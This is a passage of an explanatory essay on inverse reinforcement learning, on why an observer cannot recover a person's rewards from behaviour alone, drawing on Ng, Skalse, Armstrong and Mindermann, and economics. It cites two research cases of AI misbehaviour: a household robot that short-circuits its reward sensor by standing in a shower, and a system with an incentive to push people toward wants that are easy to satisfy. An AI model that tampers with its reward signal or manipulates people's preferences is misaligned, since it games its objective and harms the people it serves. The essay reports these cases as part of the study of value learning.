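| Home to café | 3 | 4 |
| Home to park | 0 | 6 |
| Stay in café | 2 | −1 |
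| Café to home | 0 | −5 |
| Stay in park | 6 | −2 |
| Park to home | 0 | −15 |

Ann loves being in the park. Ben loves arriving there, mildly dislikes staying and hates leaving. Anyone who wanted to do them a favour would treat them very differently. Yet these are their discounted totals for the four fixed routines that start at home:

| Routine | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the park and stay | 6 | 4 |
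| Go to the café and stay | 5 | 3 |
| Go back and forth between home and café | 4 | 2 |
| Go back and forth between home and park | 0 | −2 |

Ben's total is always 2 below Ann's, so they rank the routines in the same order.

Ben's rewards come from Ann's by potential shaping. This transformation assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. To the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it adds

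$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potentials are 2 for home, 6 for the café and 16 for the park. When Ben walks to the park, he gains half of 16. An hour later he loses 16, whether he stays or leaves, but discounting halves that loss, so the two cancel. The same happens at every later step. Only the potential of the starting point remains, and Ben loses that whatever he does next. This is true along every path, so it is also true for policies that choose at random.

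In 1999 Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They also showed that no other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, is guaranteed to do this without more knowledge of the environment.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a transformation that matters when actions have uncertain results. They call it S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the state that a step leads to. Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution if every action has the same average reward under both:

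$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big].$$

Suppose rain diverts Ann to the café on half of her trips to the park, and the trip earns her nothing either way. A reward function that gives −10 for reaching the park and +10 for ending up in the café has the same average of zero, so we can't rule it out from her decision to go. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for a step that never happens, such as going directly from the café to the park.

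### What Boltzmann-rational behaviour settles

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines its reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, if the observer knows the environment and the agent's reliability β. This is because the observer can infer from the agent's choice frequencies how much better one action is than another. When Ann is in the café, staying is worth 4 to her and going home 3, counting everything that follows. For Ben, the values are −2 and −3. Staying is better by 1 for both, so they stay equally often.

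The frequencies determine the difference between the two actions' values in each place, but not the level of those values. With two actions in each of three places, there are six average rewards to find and only three known differences. That leaves one unknown number per place, and these three numbers are the potentials.

This ambiguity is harmless within the environment where the observer collected the data. Shaping lowers every policy's total by the same amount and S′-redistribution doesn't change it, so every reward function that fits also ranks all policies correctly. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application of IRL used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer which routes travellers prefer. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The application stayed close to the environment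 that produced its data, because it recommended routes for the same kind of trip.

An agent that always acts optimally reveals less, because it never shows how bad the alternatives are. If Ann's reward for walking to the café were −10 instead of 3, she would still go to the park from home and stay in the café if she started there. But going to the café and staying would now total −8, which is worse than going back and forth between home and the park. Optimal behaviour therefore doesn't determine the ranking of the other policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that this can matter in practice, since training methods often produce a policy other than the best one.

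Records of an optimal agent's behaviour narrow down its reward function even less than its full policy would. If Ann always starts from home, she goes straight to the park, so the observer never sees what she would do in the café. The rewards in the café could be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worth a visit.

People's comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can reveal information about their rewards that their actions don't. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons determine the reward for every possible step, if people judge each stretch by adding up its rewards and make Boltzmann-style errors. For example, when comparing the single step from home to the park with doing nothing, Ann would pick each half the time, while Ben would almost always pick the step. Comparisons without errors would show only the order of the totals. The result also assumes that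 people ignore where a stretch ends. If Ann favoured the step because it would leave her in the park, the observer would mistake a future reward for an immediate one.

### How many observations the estimate needs

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula that shows how errors in an estimated policy carry over to the rewards. Their agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Its choices still follow the Boltzmann formula, except that the value of the future now includes later bonuses. The feasible reward functions are then exactly those of the form

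$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, λ is the size of the bonus, and $v$ can be any function of the state.

Because of the logarithm, an observer needs more data to learn about rare actions. To know $\ln \pi$ to within about 0.1, the observer has to see the action about 100 times. If a person takes it once in every 1,000 visits to a state, that means 100,000 visits. The rarest actions include the ones people find most repellent, so an observer may have to wait a long time to learn how strongly someone objects to something.

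Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward function $\lambda \ln \pi$, under which an action's reward is higher the more likely the policy is to take it, and future rewards have no influence on the choice. This reward function fits any policy of this kind perfectly. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods assume that $v$ is zero without stating it.

### Using the rewards in a changed environment

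The remaining ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose rain now diverts only a quarter of Ann's trips. The reward function with −10 for the park and +10 for the café used to average 0 per trip, but now averages −5. With −1,000 and +1,000, it would average −500, although Ann still neither gains nor loses anything from the trip itself. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose consequences differ between the two environments, a reward function that fits perfectly in the old one can have any average reward in the new one. Value learning can't avoid this problem, because a system that outperforms people will often change what their actions lead to.

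A change in the discount factor also separates rewards that previously led to the same behaviour. If Ann and Ben became more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, Ann would still go to the park and stay, for a total of 54. Ben would get −12 from that routine, because his dislike of staying would now add up to more than his pleasure in arriving. His best option would be to go back and forth between home and the café, for a total of −2.6. An observer who had assumed that Ben had Ann's rewards would predict the wrong routine, but one who saw his behaviour at both discount factors could rule out Ann's rewards.

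Cao and colleagues work out when two such observations are enough. They consider two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, or different transition probabilities, $T$ and $\tilde T$. The condition is that

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side of the equation is a change in the rewards that would have no effect on behaviour in one of the two settings. The condition means that only the addition of a constant could go unnoticed in both. If it holds, then either exactly one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant, or none does. If none does, at least one assumption about the agents is false.

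In the town with the café and the park, any two different discount factors satisfy the condition. It fails if people's actions don't affect where they end up, because we then can't learn from their choices how they value the future. Barely satisfying the condition is also of little use, because errors in the estimated policies are magnified more. In the town, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 magnify these errors about 40 times as much as 0.5 and 0.9 do.

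A second environment can rule out shaping without contradicting the theorem that shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, because the two results make different assumptions about what rewards depend on. Suppose a path is closed, so everyone who sets off for the park now ends up at the café. If rewards depend on the decision to set off, Ann will choose the café, for 3 instead of 0, and Ben will choose the park, for 6 instead of 4, so the observer can tell them apart. If rewards depend on the journey actually made, Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 4 whichever they choose, so neither has any reason to prefer one. Cao and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues let them depend on the outcome too, and then new transition probabilities can never reveal the potentials.

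Suitable pairs of agents are also hard to find. Two people with the same tastes and different levels of patience would work, but the observer would first have to establish that their tastes are the same.

### The same equations in economics

Economists reached much the same mathematics from a different starting point. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences, an approach now called dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's model a person always takes the best action, but its value includes a temporary influence that the observer can't see, such as a friend's phone call that makes going home more attractive today. If these influences follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the person's choices look random to the observer and follow the Boltzmann formula. Rawat and Rust show that this model and the one with a bonus for unpredictability have the same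 equations, and so the same choice probabilities. When Ann leaves the café, the economist assumes she had a good reason and others might see a mistake, but both explanations predict the same thing about how often she leaves.

Economists want to know the rewards so they can predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data can't show directly what people would do if the tax were much lower. Researchers instead estimated what people want from cars and used those estimates to simulate the market under other taxes.

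To get a single answer, economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. This is exactly enough, because the data leave one number per state undetermined. In the example, an observer who knew Ann's rewards for walking to the café and for going home from each place could work out the other three. Sometimes there is a natural choice of action and reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction in which readers who give up on a story are assumed to get a reward of zero from then on. This assumption made it possible to separate the pleasure of the current chapter from anticipation of later ones.

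A model can fit perfectly even if the assumed rewards are wrong. An observer who watches Ben but assumes that he has Ann's rewards for those three steps will recover Ann's whole table. That table will fit everything Ben does with a discount factor of 0.5, but the observer who uses it will wrongly predict that a more patient Ben would settle in the park. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. They add that some predictions about new policies are the same for every reward function that fits, so economists can make those predictions without choosing a reward function.

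Another way to get a unique answer is to restrict what rewards can depend on. Rawat and Rust discuss a method that learns a reward function and a potential separately. It recovers the true rewards up to a constant if they depend only on the state and if the same action in the same state always has the same result. In one test, researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by imitation failed completely, but one using the reward learned with this method developed a new way of crawling. Human rewards, however, probably depend on actions as well as states. Most people would object to getting a promotion by fraud, even if it led to the same job as earning it honestly.

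### Choosing environments so that rewards transfer

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so it matters which environments the observer picks. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing them, with a guarantee, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee requires that the reward be a weighted sum of features the observer knows, and that the observer have a fixed list of environments in which to ask for demonstrations.

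The method first goes through the list of environments in turn until the estimated weights are roughly right. From then on, it picks the environment that would reveal the most about the weights that are still uncertain. A weight matters only to the extent that changing it would change what the person does, so the method measures information by how sensitive the best policy in each environment is to the weights.

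The guarantee limits how much the person would lose in any environment on the list if a system acted on the learned reward. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, after $N$ demonstrations the loss is at most

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N},$$

where $d_U$ is the number of independent combinations of weights that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ also takes account of how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the first phase. If the observer went through the list in turn throughout, the corresponding bound would grow with the number of environments, because most demonstrations might come from environments with nothing new to show.

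For an environment not on the list, the bound has an extra term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. It covers the weights that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any listed one. For example, if none of the towns where the observer watches Cleo has a beach, the observer can't learn how much she would like one.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a list of 10 environments. The table shows 100 times each learner's worst loss across 1,000 new environments. In one type of list, the environments were all about equally different, while in the other, some were much alike and others differed more from the rest.

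| Learner | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when some environments differed more than others. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than simply copying the person's behaviour. In these tests, learned rewards carried over to new situations better than copied behaviour only when the demonstrations came from several environments. This advantage is the usual reason given for learning rewards.

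Another test used 100 mazes with three goals of different value. When the learner actively chose mazes from the start, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as it did from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated person then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good, a fact the learner would have missed if it had only watched people succeed.

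The version that did best in these tests lacks the guarantee, which requires the first phase. The observer also cannot calculate how long that phase should last, because the answer depends on the unknown weights, so Villin and colleagues gave it a third of the demonstrations. The simulated people kept the same rewards in every environment, but real people may not. Someone who moves to a new town can acquire new tastes there, and the observer would then be combining evidence about two different reward functions.

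## Separating what a person wants from how well they choose

The guarantees so far for recovering what people want all depend on assumptions about how well people choose. Afriat's buyer always picks the best basket, and Ann and Ben make mistakes at the rates the Boltzmann formula gives. Suppose an observer doesn't know how well a person chooses. Maria smokes ten cigarettes a day. She tells her friends that she wants to quit, and she has twice bought nicotine patches and gone back to smoking within a week. Her sister thinks she wants to quit but can't resist the cravings. A colleague thinks she likes smoking and says what her friends want to hear. The sister and the colleague agree about what Maria does but disagree about which of her actions are mistakes.

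Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour can separate what a person wants from how well they choose unless the observer assumes something about how people choose. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't help.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

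Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything between a person's wants and their actions, including intelligence, habits, false beliefs and lapses. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy, an explanation of someone's behaviour is a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy with the highest total reward. The planner that Maria's sister has in mind mostly does the same, but the policy it returns includes giving in to cravings.

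The observer in this model knows the environment and what Maria would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. New environments could separate Ann from Ben, but they can't help here because Maria's policy already covers them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano poses the same problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

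For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, only those that cannot produce Maria's policy from any reward function.

We can also put this in terms of probability. How strongly Maria's behaviour supports a reward function depends on how likely each planner was to begin with:

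$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

Her behaviour doesn't tell us $P(p)$, so the observer has to bring it from somewhere else.

### Three bad explanations of a smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any policy perfectly and that nobody would accept.

The indifferent explanation combines a reward of zero for everything with the planner that always returns $\pi$. On this account Maria wants nothing. She smokes, buys patches and complains about smoking, and would do the same whatever she wanted.

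The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever Maria does in each situation and 0 to everything else:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so it reproduces Maria's policy exactly if the reward is always highest for whatever she does. On this account, she wants each cigarette when she lights it, wants to say she is quitting when she says so, and wants to give up on the patches when she gives up on them, so none of her choices is a mistake.

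The anti-greedy explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. What Maria does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Under this explanation, Maria always does what she least wants to do.

A system that accepted the indifferent explanation would have no reason to do anything for Maria. If it accepted the greedy explanation, it would hand her cigarettes and patches whenever she would have reached for them herself. If it accepted the anti-greedy explanation, it would try to stop her from smoking, but also from eating lunch and answering the phone.

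To do better for Maria than she does for herself, a system needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Comparing predictions, the usual way to choose between models, doesn't work here because all the explanations make the same predictions. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational. He doubts that such models would work for designing a city or running a company.

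### What the wrong explanation can cost

Suppose a system has to act for Maria without knowing her planner. Its regret is the difference between the most reward it could have brought her and the reward it does bring her. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a lower bound on regret for a similar problem, in which an agent observes rewards that may be false. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any reading could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether to distrust the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes.

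Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to human rewards. If behaviour rules out no reward function, then whenever $R$ is possible, so is $-R$. Let $V_R(\pi)$ now be the total reward when the system follows policy $\pi$. Under $-R$ every total changes sign, so the best policy becomes the worst. The regrets of $\pi$ under $R$ and $-R$ therefore add up to

$$\big[\max V_R - V_R(\pi)\big] + \big[V_R(\pi) - \min V_R\big] = \max V_R - \min V_R.$$

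The system's own policy cancels out when its regrets under the two reward functions are added, so for any policy, at least one of these regrets is at least half the gap between the highest and lowest possible total reward. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the most harmful policy.

For example, an assistant could throw away Maria's cigarettes, buy her more or do nothing. If she wants to quit, these actions are worth 10, −10 and 0 to her, and if she wants to smoke, they are worth −10, 10 and 0. Throwing the cigarettes away or buying more could each lead to a regret of 20. Doing nothing limits the regret to 10, and no other choice, even a random one, has a lower worst-case regret.

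The bound is less worrying if the assistant has good reasons to favour one reward function. If it is 95 per cent sure that Maria wants to quit, the expected regret from throwing the cigarettes away is only 1, but it can't become that sure from her behaviour alone.

The choice of explanation also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes Maria switch to a more expensive brand. Her behaviour alone doesn't show whether the advertiser has served her, because her planner is rational before and after and she now wants that brand, or has overridden her wants by interfering with how she acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity gives a system a bad incentive. If the system assigns even a small probability to the new behaviour reflecting what a person really wants, pushing people towards wants that are easy to satisfy may increase its expected reward.

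### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Ambiguity of this kind is common and usually harmless. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists follow Occam's razor and choose a simple one. Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise measure of simplicity: the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Observers who prefer simple explanations can halve the probability they assign to an explanation for each extra bit in its program.

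To see what this does for Maria, take the shortest program for any explanation $(p, R)$ that fits her. With one more instruction, to apply $p$ to $R$, it outputs her policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into the indifferent planner. If $K$ stands for complexity and $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the added instructions. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations are just as easy to build from the policy.

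The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if these conversions never add more than $c$. They prove that in such a language all three bad explanations are within $c$ of the simplest explanation that fits. There is a convincing argument, though not a proof, that ordinary languages are reasonable for a small $c$. For example, picking the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison.

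They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function changes the complexity of an explanation by at most $c$. Reversing the sister's explanation gives a Maria who wants to go on smoking until it kills her, but whose choices mostly work against that goal, except when she gives in to a craving. Because the two explanations differ so little in complexity, simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer the sister's.

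These theorems don't show that a preference for simplicity picks the wrong explanation. If the sister's explanation were the shortest of all and the indifferent one were 20 bits longer, the observer would consider the sister's about a million times more probable. The reversed version would be harder to dismiss, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably itself solve the problem.

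A full explanation of a person has to get the size of each of their errors right, which takes a great deal of detail. In a well-known experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the person's policy already contains the effects of these errors, so the detail alone doesn't show that a reasonable explanation needs any information beyond the policy.

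Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from disagreement is stronger. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Anyone who divides Maria's behaviour into wants and mistakes has to take a position on such questions, and her behaviour doesn't determine which position to take. Armstrong and Mindermann add, though not as proof, that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make the division.

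The shortest program for a person's behaviour also seems unlikely to represent wants. It might simulate Maria's neurons without any separate part for what she is trying to achieve. The indifferent explanation is hardly longer than that program, whereas the sister's would also have to specify which of the resulting actions are mistakes.

### Other measures of simplicity

We can make the complexity of an explanation as small as we like by choosing the right language. We could design a language in which the sister's explanation is a single character, but we would only choose that language if we already thought she was right.

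Another idea is to count running time as well as length. This seems to penalize the greedy explanation, because finding the action with the highest reward means running Maria's policy once for every available action. The indifferent explanation takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two can also be fast if the planner has access to the reward function's code, because it can then detect that the code contains the policy and run the policy just once.

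Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work, because each bad explanation has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three bad explanations, but it would still allow combinations of them, such as one in which Maria is indifferent before noon and greedy afterwards.

### What people assume about one another

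People routinely infer each other's aims, and they often agree. The theorems apply to these inferences too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as they call them, include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Most of us assume, for example, that someone who buys nicotine patches wants to quit smoking.

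Value learning can therefore work if someone supplies suitable assumptions, but nobody knows how many it would need. A system might need only a few labelled examples of mistakes to recognize the rest, or it might need far more because human biases can differ greatly. Examples of irrelevant numbers affecting prices, for instance, would probably not teach a system to recognize racial prejudice.

How much an observer can infer about what a person wants depends heavily on what the observer assumes about how that person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour tends to zero, the observer can work out the learner's preferred action in each state, but in general nothing about how the learner ranks the other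 actions. An observer who assumes that the learner is Boltzmann-rational can estimate the whole reward function, with an accuracy that depends on how often the learner visits each state.

### Speech, brain data and language models

Asking Maria what she wants doesn't by itself rule out the three bad explanations, because saying "I want to quit" is another action in her policy, and all three account for it. To use her statement as evidence, we have to assume that people usually say what they want, and that their words are more accurate than their actions. These assumptions are plausible for Maria, but less so for a dinner guest who praises the cooking.

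Comparing words with actions can still help show what a person wants if different errors affect them. Cravings may distort what Maria does more than what she says, and politeness may do the opposite, so a want that shows up in both is more likely to be real. This fails when the same error affects both. If she wrongly believes that smoking protects her from colds, that belief may lead her both to smoke and to say she wants to continue.

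Brain data could help more, because the theorems cover only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see the difference, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

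In a discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggests Armstrong would say that a perfect model of the brain helps only if we also have a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Neuroscience might rule out many such functions, but we would still need normative assumptions to choose among the rest.

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss each other's wants and mistakes. If we described Maria to one, it would probably give much the same explanation as her sister. This is consistent with the theorems, because the text contains human judgements that act as labels. Anyone who relies on the model's answer assumes that what people write about each other's wants is roughly right. This assumption is short to state but brings in a lot of detail about how people judge one another, so normative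 assumptions may be much easier to supply than they seemed in 2018.

The model also learns the writers' errors and disagreements, and it may have little relevant data for situations nobody has written about. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he asked what else we would need. We could perfectly predict what people would say about Maria and still not know whether they are right.

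### The same problem in philosophy and economics

The philosopher David Hume argued that statements about what is the case don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of this, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison isn't exact, because Maria's desire to quit seems to be a fact about her, and someone could accept it while denying that anyone ought to help her. But calling her relapse a mistake means that she ought to have acted differently, given her aims. If we can't identify her aims without deciding which of her actions were mistakes, we can't say what she wants without a view about what she ought to do.

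Economists face this problem when they use people's choices to measure well-being. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) shows that choices alone are not enough even if people never make mistakes, because well-being can depend on the available options as well as the one chosen. In the paper's extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option. Asking her to choose between having both options and having only death doesn't help, because that choice already gives her a way to avoid death.

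More ordinary cases have the same structure. Someone who always shares with others may enjoy giving, or may do it only to avoid guilt and prefer never to have the opportunity. Even if we assume Maria's purchases are perfectly rational, we can't tell from them whether she would be happier if nobody sold cigarettes.

We can reject the idea that someone would be happiest with a painful death, but only by relying on a common-sense assumption that no choice can confirm. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that if economists already rely on such assumptions, they can also make reasonable ones that reveal people's mistakes. Suppose that after six heads in a row, someone accepts worse odds in order to bet on tails. If money is worth the same to them however the coin lands, they must believe that tails is now more likely than heads, an error known as the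 gambler's fallacy. Suppose they would also rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. Since they expect tails, they must prefer blueberries. An observer who assumed that they thought heads and tails equally likely could not have inferred from this choice which berry they prefer.

This method uses situations in which we know what someone wants to infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe the same approach for sequences of actions. In tennis, for example, we can assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, which makes it easier to infer the server's beliefs from how they play.

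Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may not be clear what the mistake was. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. Her behaviour fits two explanations. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case the later choice is better for her, or she may have understood the pain but lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case the earlier choice is better.

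Kőszegi and Rabin report an experiment in which long-term heroin users put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered less than those who were craving one, although the future situation was the same for both. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced users underestimate cravings when they don't have them. But the price difference alone could also mean that people with cravings overestimate how much they will want the dose later.

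### When there may be no true preference to find

Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to work out what the person would have chosen without reasoning errors, a method called preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they become actions. Dividing a person into a reward function and a planner has much the same structure.

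Their main objection is that the inner agent may not exist. In one experiment, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups had to decide whether to leave with a mug or with money, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

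Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They ask whether the display would still affect his choice if he had perfect intelligence, information, memory and self-control. If his reasoning showed that fruit was better for him, he would take the fruit. But his reasons might not settle which is better, and then he would make no error by following his inclination to take whichever is at the front. In that case, Joe would have no hidden preference for an economist to discover.

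They accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more for the same electricity. They also allow that a model with two conflicting systems in the mind may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Maria may therefore be one of the easier cases, because she has a stated aim and a record of failing to achieve it, while much of what people choose comes with neither.

*The econ within or the econ above* (2022) points out that economists have no explicit consensus on what purified preferences are supposed to be. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) suggests that they could be the preferences someone ought to have, given their underlying desires and the requirements of rationality, rather than preferences that already exist inside the person. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but she argues that it still doesn't guarantee a single answer.

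Suppose someone is choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. On some days they prefer the first and on others the second, and they consider the day irrelevant to the choice. Rationality may require them to settle on a consistent preference, but it doesn't determine which one, and their desires may not either. Thoma calls it a fallacy to conclude that because people ought to have precise preferences, there must already be a precise fact about what is best for them.

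Thoma's argument goes further than the theorems about planners, which show only that behaviour fits too many answers. If she is right, even complete knowledge of someone's mind may leave some of their preferences open. She notes that economists can avoid the fallacy by allowing rankings to be incomplete. One such approach, by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, keeps only the comparisons on which a person's choices agree across contexts. We could use it to conclude that the renter prefers a large flat with a short commute to a small one with a long commute, while leaving the original two flats unranked.

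## Guarantees for people whose errors follow a known pattern

Nobody can separate Maria's wants from her mistakes without assuming something about how she chooses. The assumptions that restore a guarantee vary in strength, and some are much more plausible than others.

### Mistakes that lean towards the better option

In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues prove that pairwise choices can be enough to recover a person's utility function even if the person makes random mistakes, as long as they choose the better option more often than not. An experimenter draws pairs of baskets at random, and the person picks the better basket with a probability that can vary between pairs but never falls below some fixed level above one half. The experimenter then picks the candidate utility function that agrees with the most choices, which she can do without knowing these probabilities.

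To see why this works, suppose a person finds 8 apples and 2 loaves exactly as good as 4 of each, but under one candidate utility function that basket is as good as 5 of each. Offered 8 apples and 2 loaves or 4.5 of each, the person will usually take the 4.5 of each, while the candidate predicts the opposite. If utility can't change too abruptly, the candidate also gets the person's usual choice wrong for all pairs close to this one, so it is wrong about some minimum share of random questions. On those questions, the person's choices match the true utility function more often than the candidate, so with enough answers the true function matches more of them overall.

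If the utility of a basket is the number $u$ for which the person would be equally happy with $u$ of every good, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the largest error in the learned utilities is at most

$$C\left(K\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/D},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $V$ is the VC dimension of the candidate preferences, and $C$ and $K$ don't depend on the person. $D$ is twice the number of goods. (The theorem gives a smaller $D$ for one of its two cases, but the proof supports only this one.) Halving the bound takes 256 times as many answers with two goods, and about a trillion times as many with ten. The bound is also useless unless $V$ is finite, so the experimenter still has to restrict the candidates.

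The assumption about errors is strong enough to exclude Boltzmann-rational people, because their choices approach an even split as two options become equally good. It also excludes anyone who is usually wrong about some kinds of choice. If Maria's sister is right, cravings make Maria choose the worse option most of the time when cigarettes are involved. The utility function that matches most of her choices would then rank smoking above not smoking, however many choices the experimenter saw.

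### What a doctor's threshold reveals

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. In its main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor might treat a patient who isn't having one or fail to treat a patient who is, and an observer wants to know how the doctor weighs these two mistakes.

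Only the relative cost of the two mistakes affects the decision, so we can scale the costs to add up to 1. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and $1 - c$ the cost of missing a heart attack. If the evidence puts the probability of a heart attack at $q$, treating costs $c(1-q)$ on average and not treating costs $(1-c)q$. Treating is at least as good when

$$(1-c)\,q \ge c\,(1-q), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q \ge c.$$

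A doctor with $c = 0.1$ considers missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, and treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least 10 per cent.

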